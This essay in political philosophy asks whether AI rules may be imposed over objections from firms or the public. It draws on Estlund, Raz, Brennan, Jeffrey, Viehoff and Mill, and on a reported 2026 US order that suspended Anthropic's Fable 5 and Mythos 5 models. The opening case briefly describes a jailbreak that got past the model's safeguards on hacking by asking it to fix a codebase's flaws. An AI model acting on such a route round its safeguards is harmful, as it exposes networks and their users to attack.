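# Whether AI Regulation May Legitimately Be Imposed over Industry or Public Opposition

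## What it means to impose AI regulation legitimately

The legitimacy of AI regulation concerns who may make binding rules for AI, and on what grounds, when the people or companies bound by them object. Governments can regulate AI through statutes, licences, compulsory safety tests, or orders that take a product off the market, and nearly all such rules bind someone who did not ask for them. Some researchers and officials defend unwelcome rules by arguing that they understand the dangers better than the firms that build AI systems or the public that uses them. Firms often reply that they understand the technology better than officials do. The dispute over whether expertise justifies authority long predates AI. Plato held that the wise should govern, and political philosophers still disagree about whether knowing what is best gives anyone a right to command.

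### A dispute over one model

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two newest models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, also covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and it did so that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

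The officials' letter gave no details of the danger. From what officials said verbally, the company gathered that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep Fable's users from its stronger hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it denied that the directive came from such a process. Some users also wanted the model back, and a petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, asked the agency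 to rescind the directive. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

The parties were arguing about at least three questions. The first is whether the order was a good one, which depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was and how much harm eighteen days of restrictions did. The second is whether the Commerce Department had the right to give the order. Anthropic's complaint about the process concerns this second question, so it would still apply if the jailbreak had been grave. Its technical rebuttal concerns the first, so it would still apply if Congress had passed a statute for exactly this purpose. The third question is whether people believed the department had the right, which they might or might not have, whatever the answers to the other two.

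The reactions Kahn collected mix these together. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether he was seeing a legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its product as dangerous. Ball also guessed that some people who fear AI threatens humanity's survival might welcome the order because it would slow development. Such a person could like the result without having a view on whether the department was entitled to bring it about.

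### Good rules, rightful rules and popular rules

A rule is justified if its content is good on balance, whoever made it. It is legitimate if the body that made it had the right to make and enforce it. The philosopher Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, gives a stricter definition: a state acts legitimately when it may morally issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". This excludes a command whose only merit is that it happens to be wise. Political authority is the power to give others a duty to obey. In Estlund's example, if a state's demand for taxes does nothing to make a person morally obliged to pay, the state lacks authority over him in that matter; if it wrongly jails him for not paying, it acts illegitimately. Some philosophers hold that a state may rightly issue and enforce a command that its citizens have no duty to obey. Anthropic's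 prompt compliance is therefore weak evidence that the state has authority over it, because a company may obey out of fear of the penalty rather than duty.

A good rule can lack legitimacy. Suppose that the jailbreak really would have let attackers into hospital networks, but the official who signed the order had no power over software. The order's content would be right, but the official would still have lacked the authority to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) attributes a general version of this point to Philip Pettit, who holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. John Rawls disagreed in part. He thought that just institutions were always legitimate, although unjust ones could be legitimate too. His claim concerns whole institutions, though, and it seems compatible with a just government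 overstepping its powers in a particular order.

The opposite case, in which a rightful decision is mistaken, is more familiar. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) uses a jury trial as its model. A jailer who privately concludes that the jury got it wrong may not free the prisoner, at least within limits. The verdict has moral force because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right, and it does not lose that force each time the procedure fails.

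Popularity is distinct from both legitimacy and justification. Suppose a legislature bans medical chatbots after one widely reported death, four in five voters approve, and the ban causes more deaths than it prevents. The ban would have public support and possibly legitimacy, but it would not be justified. Sociologists since Max Weber have used "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that a body has the right to rule, but "perceived legitimacy" is a better term because the belief can be wrong. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They add that people grow less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, which is a reason for caution about public trust in both AI firms and governments.

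Some evidence also suggests that people's views on who has the right to decide depend on what decision they want. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes an experiment in which participants did tedious work for a fixed income and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organisations received the money. The more influence a voting system gave them, the more they would pay to take part in it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most also expected, correctly, to find other people's choices of organisation acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mostly to send the money where they wanted it, rather than for the sake of participating. If this carries over to AI (a large step from student participants and small donations), then survey answers about whether a regulator has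 the right to ban a model will partly reflect whether people want the model banned.

### From knowing better to ruling

The case for imposing rules on people who object often comes down to an argument in three steps. Estlund names them as three tenets:

1. The truth tenet: there are correct standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
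2. The knowledge tenet: relatively few people know those standards better than others do.
3. The authority tenet: their better knowledge warrants their having political authority over everyone else.

Anyone who accepts all three claims accepts epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. Applied to AI, the argument is that there are correct answers about which systems are harmful, some people know those answers better than others, and those people may therefore make the rules.

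Estlund's tenets concern normative standards, meaning what a community ought to do, while a claim about harm is partly a claim of fact. A security researcher may know better than anyone how often a jailbreak works without knowing better than anyone how many hospital outages a country should risk for cheaper software repair. The knowledge tenet has to cover both factual and normative judgments, and evidence of skill at the first is not evidence of skill at the second.

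Estlund's truth tenet needs only a minimal sense of truth, in which it is true that discrimination is unjust if discrimination is in fact unjust. The authority tenet can be stated in stronger or weaker forms. *Making truth safe for democracy*, an earlier essay by Estlund, states it as the claim that knowledge is "a strong moral reason" for holding power, and other reasons might outweigh a strong reason. That weaker claim could justify giving experts a say in decisions, but to override everyone else's objection, they need something closer to a title to rule.

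Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* distinguishes three objections to the argument for epistocracy. Some democrats deny that political questions have true answers, others say that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread, and Estlund rejects the inference from knowing the answers to having the authority to rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Joseph Raz has given the best-known condition under which that inference would hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, a body normally has authority over a person if he would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying its directives than by relying on his own judgment.

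The five main positions on AI rules differ in which of the three tenets they accept. Defenders of expert authority typically accept all three. People who appeal to a moral duty to prevent serious harm accept the truth and knowledge tenets, that there are correct answers and that some people see them sooner, but they base the right to act on the duty rather than the knowledge. Those who require democratic consent can accept the truth and knowledge tenets but reject the authority tenet. Defenders of freedom for developers and users doubt that any central body knows enough, and most would reject the authority tenet even if one did. Those who would divide the decision accept the truth and knowledge tenets but give experts authority only over questions that an elected body has delegated to them.

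In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, Brennan, a prominent advocate of epistocracy, agrees with Estlund that the authority tenet is false. He replaces it with an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies reducing their power over others. His tenet is easier to defend, but he acknowledges that it leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power. A safety agency could use it to argue that badly informed voters should have less say over AI, but the agency would still have to explain why it should have the power to recall a model.

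### Who is resisting whom

"Imposing a rule over opposition" can describe quite different situations, and how much the claim to know better has to carry depends on which one a government is in:

- Firms resist a rule that the public supports. Officials who override the firms can point to the voters. Expertise helps them write a competent rule, but their right to make it need not depend on knowing more than the firms.
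- The public resists a rule that experts support. Here the expert mandate, the claim to authority that rests on knowing better what is harmful, has to do most of the work, unless elected representatives vote for the rule against current opinion and answer for it later.
- Firms and the public both resist. The problem of right is the same as when the public alone resists, and there is a practical problem on top, since regulators usually need information from firms and cooperation from users.
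- The public wants a rule, and officials or firms refuse it because they claim to know better.

Opinion polls can partly show which of these is common. The Fable order clearly involved a firm that resisted. The petition shows that some users also objected, but it is not evidence of what the public at large thought.

Officials or firms that refuse a rule the public wants may be relying on the same argument from expertise that regulators use to impose a rule the public opposes. A minister who tells voters that the law they want would do more harm than good is claiming that there is a correct answer about harm, that he knows it better than they do, and that his answer should therefore prevail. A laboratory's chief executive makes the same claim by releasing a model over public objections on the grounds that the objectors do not understand the technology. Anyone who thinks that expertise gives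 a regulator no right to command must also reject it as a justification when it is the only one a minister or an executive offers.

The executive can reply that he commands nobody and only does what the law allows, which requires no authority over other people. On Estlund's definition of authority, this difference may be decisive. But Stone and Mittelstadt use a wider notion, power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and they argue that private power of this kind also needs to be legitimated. They write about software that helps decide about bail, jobs and benefits, but a decision to release a powerful model seems to fit their definition. They do allow that powers already legitimated by a government's laws need no fresh approval, so the disagreement becomes whether existing law was ever meant to cover what the firm is now doing. The minister is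 in a weaker position if he refuses to regulate through pre-emption, a federal law that blocks states from making their own rules, because he is then commanding somebody. If he won an election on a promise not to regulate, however, he is relying on consent and does not need to know better than anyone else.

### Whose consent

People who oppose a rule often say nobody consented to it. They may mean that individuals did not agree to it, that no accountable institution approved it, or that the industry did not accept it.

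Consent by each person is the most demanding standard. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without his own consent. Estlund objects that most people have never consented to their government, so the standard would leave no state with any authority. For AI, it would give every developer a veto. Personal consent matters in smaller settings. For example, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's agreement, not the doctor's skill. A Fable user can likewise accept a risk to himself, but not on behalf of a hospital that somebody else attacks with the model. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to use force to prevent such third-party harm, meaning harm to people who did not choose the risk.

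Some philosophers replace the consent people gave with the consent they would or should give. Immanuel Kant asked whether everyone could have consented to a law. Estlund argues that if it would be morally wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, the authority can bind them as though they had agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Simmons objects that people who appeal to hypothetical consent confuse showing that an arrangement is good with showing that it has a right to rule. His objection is especially pressing for AI rules, because a regulator who says the public would agree if it understood the danger is claiming to know better than the public, which still has not agreed.

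Democratic consent works through elections, legislatures, referendums, or bodies answerable to them, and does not require everyone to agree. People who lose the vote have still had a share in the decision. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, requires a strict connection between voters and official action. Voters elect a parliament, a statute must explicitly delegate any power to interfere with freedom or property, and the official who uses that power must owe his post to a government that parliament put in office. The Fable order had a connection of this general sort, since Congress had given the executive its export-control powers and an elected president chose the head of the department. But it is doubtful whether legislators who wrote rules for exports had authorised officials to use them in a way that also took a commercial AI service away from Americans. Even a legally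 valid delegation can carry very little democratic approval for a particular use of the power.

A regulated industry's agreement is different from general consent, though people sometimes report the two as if they were the same. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* reports that the government lifted its ban after the company agreed to government evaluation of its models, to sharing information about safeguards and to prompt reporting of vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed while an order was keeping its best product off the market, so the agreement was closer to a settlement than to free consent. Even if it had agreed freely, the company would have spoken only for itself, and not for its users or for anyone an attacker might harm. Industry agreement still has some value, because firms know what a test costs to run and are more likely to follow a rule they helped to write. It can also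 be a sign that a rule serves the firms' own interests. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to bend regulation to its own advantage. Whether or not he is right about Anthropic, laboratories' support for a rule, or their opposition to it, does not show whether the rule has democratic consent.

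## The case for letting those who know best decide

The strongest case for an expert mandate starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a body can have authority over people who never agreed to it if it helps them do what they already ought to do. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nothing could justify what Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, calls "subjecting one's will to that of another". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Wolff held that a rational person must always act on his own moral assessment, so anyone who obeys a command regardless of its merits fails in that duty. Raz replied that a person who cares about acting rightly sometimes does better by letting someone else judge.

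### Raz's two conditions

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a person if he would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting its directives as binding and trying to follow them than by judging for himself.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its patient records. The managers already have reasons to protect patients' privacy and to save nurses' time. A safety agency that has attacked the agent in hundreds of tests can probably weigh those reasons better than they can. Raz requires the agency to decide mainly on such reasons, which already apply to the hospital, and not on a minister's popularity. If the agency then forbids the connection, the managers should not count its disapproval as one more drawback and decide again, because they would bring back the errors the agency was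 there to correct. An order, unlike advice, replaces the considerations the agency has already weighed. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains that Raz compares this to a court's verdict, which the parties may not reopen.

This argument is strong partly because it assumes little about experts, who need not be wise in general or deserve power. The person who defers need not be ignorant either, since Raz also mentions bias and weakness of resolve as reasons to defer. Bias matters a good deal for AI, because a developer may know its model better than any official and still misjudge the risks of releasing it when its revenue depends on the release.

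Raz thought coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Three laboratories might each be willing to wait another month to run more safety tests, but only if the other two did the same. An agency that orders all three to wait helps each of them act on a reason it already had. The agency can do this even if it knows less about the models than the laboratories do, as long as it can judge well when a shared delay is worthwhile.

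However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, directives are binding under the thesis only on people who would do better by following them, and only on the matters where they would. This is why Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim. A security researcher who understands a jailbreak better than the agency's staff do may have no duty to accept their view of it. This is a problem for regulators because the objectors with the most technical knowledge often work for the firms that the regulators want to bind. To claim authority over these people, an agency has to argue that their judgment is biased or that the matter requires coordination.

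Under Raz's second condition, the independence condition, a body has no authority over matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, even if it would choose better. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would find for himself, but it is still better that he chooses his own friends. An agency that told adults which AI companion to talk to would face the same objection, whereas nobody has a comparable interest in deciding for himself whether to expose a hospital network to attack. The condition therefore counts mostly against paternalism and much less against rules that prevent harm to others.

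Medical chatbots are one of the hard cases in between. A bad answer could kill the person who asked, but people also care a lot about deciding for themselves how to look after their own bodies. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. If so, they cannot know whether the regulator has authority over them on that matter.

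Stephen Darwall, another critic, gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would earn more by following all her instructions. The client seems to owe her no obedience, and she has no standing to demand it. Raz could answer that people are free not to pursue higher returns, so the adviser's instructions bind only a client who wants those returns. That answer helps a safety regulator, because a developer isn't free to give up other people's safety as an investor is free to give up money. Raz also insisted that his thesis concerns the power to impose duties, and that a right to rule is something further. A regulator that relied on the thesis would therefore still have to justify fining people who disobey.

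Thomas Christiano's counterexample is harder to answer. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they could hire. Following their orders serves his own reasons better, so the thesis appears to give the Nazis authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nathan Adams's repair, which also requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people must do. Better judgment would then not be enough, so an AI agency would have to be honest about its tests as well as good at running them.

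### The right to a competent decision

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. One ignored the evidence, one relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted the man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and the state may not enforce them. He generalises this into a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to use force or threats of force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of decisions that an incompetent or morally unreasonable body makes, or that anyone makes incompetently or unreasonably.

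The principle concerns how people reach a decision, whether or not the decision turns out to be correct. Brennan describes a physician who asks a witch doctor what to prescribe for bronchitis. The witch doctor tosses some alphabet soup and reads off the name of a drug. Even if it happens to be the right drug, the physician has wronged the patient by exposing him to an undue risk. A good general record does not excuse a careless decision, because a defendant whom a jury convicted carelessly can fairly complain even if the same jury took care over every other case. If a careful jury makes an honest mistake, however, Brennan's principle does not stop the state from enforcing the verdict.

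Brennan's main target is universal suffrage. He would restrict voting to citizens who can demonstrate competence, perhaps through an exam, although he accepts that this might be unjust because reasonable people would disagree about how much competence to require. But he also applies the principle to police officers, judges, bureaucrats and ministers, and this application is more useful for AI policy. Legislators would violate the principle if they banned medical chatbots after a single death without asking how many people the chatbots help. So would officials who ordered a model off the market because of a jailbreak that nobody in their department had tried.

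The principle is probably easier to defend for a licensing board than for an electorate. Like a jury, a board has few members and decides particular cases, and it can also give written reasons. Screening a dozen board members costs a government little, but screening tens of millions of voters would be expensive, and whichever party wrote the exam would be tempted to misuse it.

Like Brennan's anti-authority tenet, the principle can disqualify an ignorant legislature but cannot transfer its power to an agency. It also covers only decisions imposed by force, which seems to exclude a company's decision to release a dangerous model, though Brennan's underlying reason, that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, does seem to apply to the company. One arrangement he lists in *Return of the Philosopher King?* is an "epistocratic veto", under which a democratic body passes all the laws and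 a body with restricted membership may strike them down. The restricted body could block a foolish ban on AI, but it could not require safety tests that the legislature had refused to require.

### Limited epistocracy

Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends limited epistocracy, a system that would give experts the power to issue rules as well as block them. Specialised institutions would rule, but only within their own area of expertise, which has to be a non-political subject such as medicine or climate science. Such an institution has knowledge that ordinary citizens could not work out for themselves even with the data, and they ought to believe what it tells them about its subject. The state would enforce its directives, whereas a think tank or an advisory committee only makes recommendations.

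Jeffrey's examples include the European Chemicals Agency, which restricts products containing ammonium nitrate, and FEMA, the American disaster-relief agency. The same reasoning extends to regulators that require manufacturers to run trials before selling a medicine, certify an aircraft's design before airlines carry passengers in it, or license nuclear reactors and keep inspecting them. These bodies fit Raz's thesis well because patients and passengers cannot run clinical trials or inspect aircraft themselves. The thesis fits worst when a dying patient wants an unapproved drug and accepts the danger, since the independence condition then counts against the regulator.

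An AI licensing body on this pattern would cover models above some threshold of computing power or measured ability. A developer would submit a model along with its own test results. The body's staff would then try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and check how well the safeguards held. They could refuse a licence or grant one on conditions, such as allowing only vetted security firms to use the strongest hacking abilities. After release, they would investigate reported jailbreaks and could order a repair or a suspension. In the Fable case, staff like these would already have had the model when the jailbreak appeared. They could have tested the jailbreak themselves and checked whether other public models found the same flaws, the central point of Anthropic's technical rebuttal.

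Most existing regulators, though, are not epistocratic by Jeffrey's strict definition. The chemicals agency gets its power from the European Parliament through the Commission. She concedes that American agencies arguably fail her test too, since the president and Congress give them their authority and could have given it to a think tank owned by a congressman's family. A true specialised institution would hold its authority because of its expertise, whether or not elected officials approved. She suggests merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a forecast of disaster would trigger emergency powers without a decision by a president or governor. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of scientists, chosen by other scientists, whose finding that a model was dangerous would suspend it without a minister's approval.

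Her best candidate for an existing institution of this kind is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on the European Union's ban on seal products. The example is weak because governments signed and ratified the treaties that set up the organisation. Bodies that make binding rules purely because they know best are hard to find.

Jeffrey argues that specialised institutions would nonetheless be legitimate. She holds that a state must not interfere arbitrarily with people's liberty, and that an institution acting on the best available science does not do so. She adds that experts independent of elected officials would also be free of lobbyists and party agendas. That seems optimistic for AI, because an independent panel would still depend on the laboratories for access to their models and might recruit its members from their staff.

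She takes more seriously the objection that such institutions leave citizens no basis for dissent. She compares the citizens to students whose laboratory director forbids an experiment, saying it will fail, but cannot explain why in terms they would understand. The students have reason to believe and obey her, and they could find grounds for disagreeing only by running the experiment. Similarly, citizens who ought to believe an agency's findings and obey its orders may have no rational way to contest them.

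Jeffrey proposes that directives offer options that suit different values. An AI agency might let a developer either remove a model's ability to write attack code or keep that ability and restrict the model to vetted users. Developers who care most about wide access would choose the first, and those who care most about helping security firms would choose the second. But the options can be unfair. Jeffrey imagines a directive during Liberia's Ebola outbreak that lets people either evacuate or, if they prefer traditional medicine and local rituals, pay a fine. Some of them could not afford the fine and so would have no real second option. A small developer could face a similar problem if every route to a licence required tests that only the largest companies can afford.

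### Picking the right expert

Defenders of an expert mandate generally assume that people can tell who the experts are. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that the case fails on this point. Expert authority, he says, is supposed to compensate for our own unreliability, and it fails to do so if we are just as unreliable at picking the expert. He accepts that some people know better than others, and his objection does not depend on Estlund's charge that going from "expert" to "boss" is a fallacy.

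Suppose a person judges correctly 60% of the time whether an AI product is safe. A good agency is right 80% of the time, so he would gain 20 percentage points by following it. But a bad agency is right only 40% of the time, and he cannot tell the two apart. If he picks one at random and follows it, he will be right 60% of the time, the average of 80% and 40%, which is no better than using his own judgment.

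More generally, if he picks the good agency with probability $p$, he will be right with probability $0.8p + 0.4(1-p)$:

| How often he picks the good agency | How often he ends up right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 76% |

The 20% row shows how he would do if he chose at random among one good agency and four bad ones, and he would do better to ignore them all. In the 60% row, he is no better at picking agencies than at judging products, but he still gains a little. This is somewhat at odds with Viehoff, who says that a person must usually be considerably more reliable at identifying the authority than at judging the matter itself. Viehoff would be right if the bad agency always gave the wrong answer, since the man would then have to pick correctly more than 75% of the time. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how bad the bad agencies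 are and how many there are.

Raz agrees that people must be able to identify the authority. As Placani quotes him, a body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets the two conditions. Viehoff makes this requirement comparative and adds another. Political authority has to cover most of a population, so people must also converge on the same expert. If each half of a country reliably identifies a different good adviser, neither adviser has authority over the country.

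Viehoff thinks convergence is unlikely because political decisions usually require moral expertise, which is hard to check. A doctor on a plane who tells a passenger how to revive someone needs only medical knowledge, because the passenger already has a duty to help. Governments usually tell people what to do all things considered, which means deciding how to balance competing goals. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits him, but he can check another person's moral record only against his own moral views, and people in a diverse society have different views.

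For AI regulation, this suggests that the objection has less force against an agency's factual judgments than against its value judgments. People who disagree about politics could still agree on which laboratory best predicts whether a jailbreak will work, but probably not on who best judges which risks are worth taking. Refusing a licence involves both kinds of judgment, and people who see that an agency is good at the factual kind may not notice that nobody has checked how well it makes value judgments.

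People might instead follow a body because of some visible mark, such as an official title, without checking its expertise. That would help them as long as real experts held the title. Viehoff expects fewer titleholders to be experts over time, since power and money give non-experts a reason to acquire the title. People who obey whoever holds it won't notice the change, and in politics there is usually no third party to correct them.

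### Letting institutions do the picking

A defender of expert authority can reply that hardly anyone picks experts without help. Agencies can publish their track records and test data, and governments can pay rival reviewers to look for mistakes. Suppose the two agencies each publish ten past decisions that later events have settled, and the person follows whichever agency got more of them right, tossing a coin if they tie. If the decisions are independent, he will pick the good agency about 97% of the time and be right about 79% of the time, almost as often as if he had known from the start which agency was better. He doesn't need to know anything about AI to do this, but he does need to be able to count and to trust whoever marked the decisions right or wrong.

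Marking them is the difficult part. Events can show whether some predictions were right, such as a prediction that nobody will break a particular safeguard within a year. They seldom show whether an agency was right to refuse a model, because nobody sees what the model would have done. Open data helps, since outsiders can repeat the tests, but security agencies often keep their evidence secret, and in the Fable case a rival reviewer would have had nothing to check.

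Reviewers can also make experts harder to identify. Jeffrey says that non-experts broadly agree about who the scientific experts are because they trust professional credentials. Viehoff agrees that scientific expertise is easier to identify than moral expertise, but warns that determined people can destroy the conditions that make it identifiable, and suggests that climate change denial may have worked this way. A company that wanted to weaken an AI agency could pay reviewers to disagree with the agency. The public would then see credentials on both sides and might do no better than chance at choosing whom to trust.

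Viehoff does allow a different argument for giving experts power, that they should fill offices which already have authority on other grounds. He distinguishes this from the claim that people must obey someone because he is an expert. If everyone follows whoever holds an office, they are better off when the more reliable candidate holds it, even if they could never have identified him themselves. Only those who choose the office-holder, or write the rules for choosing him, need to be good at recognising reliability. Viehoff adds that rules meant to last for decades may select for skills that matter now and exclude people whose skills are needed later. This is a reason not to make today's specialisms a requirement for serving on an AI licensing board.

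This approach answers most of the worry about picking, but it gives up the claim that knowledge creates the right to rule. The board's power to command would come from whatever gives the office its authority, such as a statute. Its members' knowledge would be a reason to appoint them, though Viehoff thinks it is not always a decisive one. If an office has authority partly because citizens chose its holder as equals, an appointment method that improved decisions by excluding citizens could reduce that authority.

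## The case for acting on a moral duty to prevent harm

People who assert a moral mandate for AI rules base their claim to authority on a duty to prevent serious wrong or harm, whatever most people want. They think preventing a catastrophe is like grabbing the arm of a man who is about to push a stranger in front of a train. A bystander may do that without special knowledge of trains or a vote by the other passengers. This argument seems to avoid the problem of picking the right expert, since anyone can have a duty to stop a killing.

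### Mill's harm principle

Most versions of the argument start from *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". Mill left little room for paternalism, which means restricting someone for his own good. In his example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, the official may warn him but not stop him, since only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth the danger. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too confused to think.

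An adult who asks a chatbot whether he can halve his own dose of blood-pressure tablets is like the man on the risky bridge. Under Mill's principle, a regulator could require a warning but not impose a ban. An attacker who uses a model to shut down a hospital puts patients at risk without their consent. Many uses fall between these two cases. When a parent asks about a baby's fever, for example, the baby bears the risk of the parent's choice. Opponents of a rule have an incentive to call it paternalism, and supporters to call it protection of others, so it helps to ask who would get hurt if the product failed.

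Mill thought "a definite risk of damage" to other people was enough to take a matter out of the province of liberty, even if no harm had happened yet. This is why he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty but not a private citizen for being drunk. He also denied that harm to others always justifies interference. A candidate who wins a job harms those who lose, and society rightly allows it. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses work to AI is harmed, but Mill would not have thought this a reason to ban the software.

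Of Mill's examples, the sale of poisons is the closest to AI. People buy poisons for murder and also for useful purposes, and a ban would stop both. Mill therefore preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer, the quantity and the stated purpose. A rule that lets only vetted security firms use a model's strongest hacking abilities would be a modern version of the register. A freeze on development is nearer to the ban that Mill rejected, although he was thinking of substances that kill a few people at a time.

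Mill's harm principle does not specify who may enforce it. He wrote of what "society" may do, and he spent much of *On Liberty* worrying about how majorities use that power. His principle can help show that a measure is justified, but the body imposing it still needs a right to do so.

### Risks that a majority cannot license

Holders of the moral view try to establish a right to override objectors by arguing that each person has a claim that others not put his life at serious risk, and that only he can give it up. A company's directors may gamble with its money, but not with a stranger's life. Nor can a majority of voters accept the risk for him, because their votes do not add up to his agreement. Suppose a firm wants to test rockets over a village of a hundred people, and sixty vote in favour because the tests will bring jobs. The sixty have accepted the risk for themselves, but it is hard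 to see how they could have accepted it for the other forty. On this view, a company has no right to expose bystanders to catastrophe and a majority has no right to license it, so anyone who prevents the exposure takes away nothing that either had a right to.

But almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk. Any car journey might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, so an absolute claim against being put at risk would rule out driving. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid some risky activities but owe compensation to those whom the ban disadvantages. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, offers a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Roughly, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's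 advantage.

Driving probably passes Hansson's test, since most pedestrians also benefit from cars and lorries. Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is a much less clear case. A developer can argue that everyone will benefit from new medicines. Opponents can answer that a handful of firms will take most of the profit, that nobody can opt out, and that anyone killed by AI would get no benefits. Both sides can therefore accept the test and disagree about the result. Somebody then has to judge which risks are fair, and defenders of the moral view have not yet explained why that judgment can be made without a vote.

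The case for acting on a moral duty to prevent harm is stronger when the people at risk have no vote. Children and people not yet born cannot vote. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States, so if an American laboratory caused a global catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be people to whom American officials were not accountable. If Americans voted against regulation, the vote would show at most that Americans accepted the risk.

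This argument is a strong reply to someone who thinks a domestic majority settles the matter, but a weaker reason to give power to any particular guardian. Children and foreigners also lose if a freeze delays a malaria drug, so somebody has to weigh their interests on both sides. They did not choose the campaigner or official who offers to do it, and future people cannot remove a guardian who gets it wrong.

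### How far abolition went through Parliament

The abolition of the British slave trade is probably the best example of a moral cause defeating an industry. In the late eighteenth century Britain was the leading slave-trading nation, and the merchants of Liverpool and the owners of Caribbean plantations had powerful friends in Parliament. In 1787 a small group, mostly Quakers, founded a society to end the trade. The people the trade harmed most had no vote, and the approval of the House of Commons did not make their enslavement permissible.

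British campaigners against the slave trade won by persuading the House of Commons. William Wilberforce lost there by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. A year later the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords did not pass the measure. In 1796 Wilberforce lost by four votes. In 1806 the abolitionists won a narrower act that stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, and in February 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the trade. Slavery continued in the colonies. In 1833 Parliament passed an act that ended it in most of the empire, and the government paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

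The abolition of the slave trade is weak evidence that a moral minority may impose its view without winning a vote. The campaigners lost in Parliament for sixteen years and kept returning to it. They were also probably not a minority for long. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade, in a country where only a few hundred thousand men could vote. Manchester, which had no member of Parliament of its own, produced more than ten thousand signatures in 1788. Much of the public seems to have wanted abolition while an industry and an unrepresentative legislature resisted it. In such a case, the moral and democratic arguments support the same policy.

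Britain came closer to pure imposition when it tried to stop other countries' slave ships. In the case of *Le Louis* in 1817, the British judge Sir William Scott ruled that the navy had no right to search a French slave ship in peacetime. He detested the trade, but he did not think a good end entitled one country to police the others. In 1845, however, Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, claiming that an old treaty allowed this, which Brazil denied. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize them. Brazil passed its own law against the trade that year, and the trade collapsed soon afterwards. Historians disagree about how much the navy contributed to this, but anyone who thinks Britain acted rightly has to accept that a good enough cause can sometimes justify overriding people who had no say in the decision.

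### Bostrom's vulnerable world

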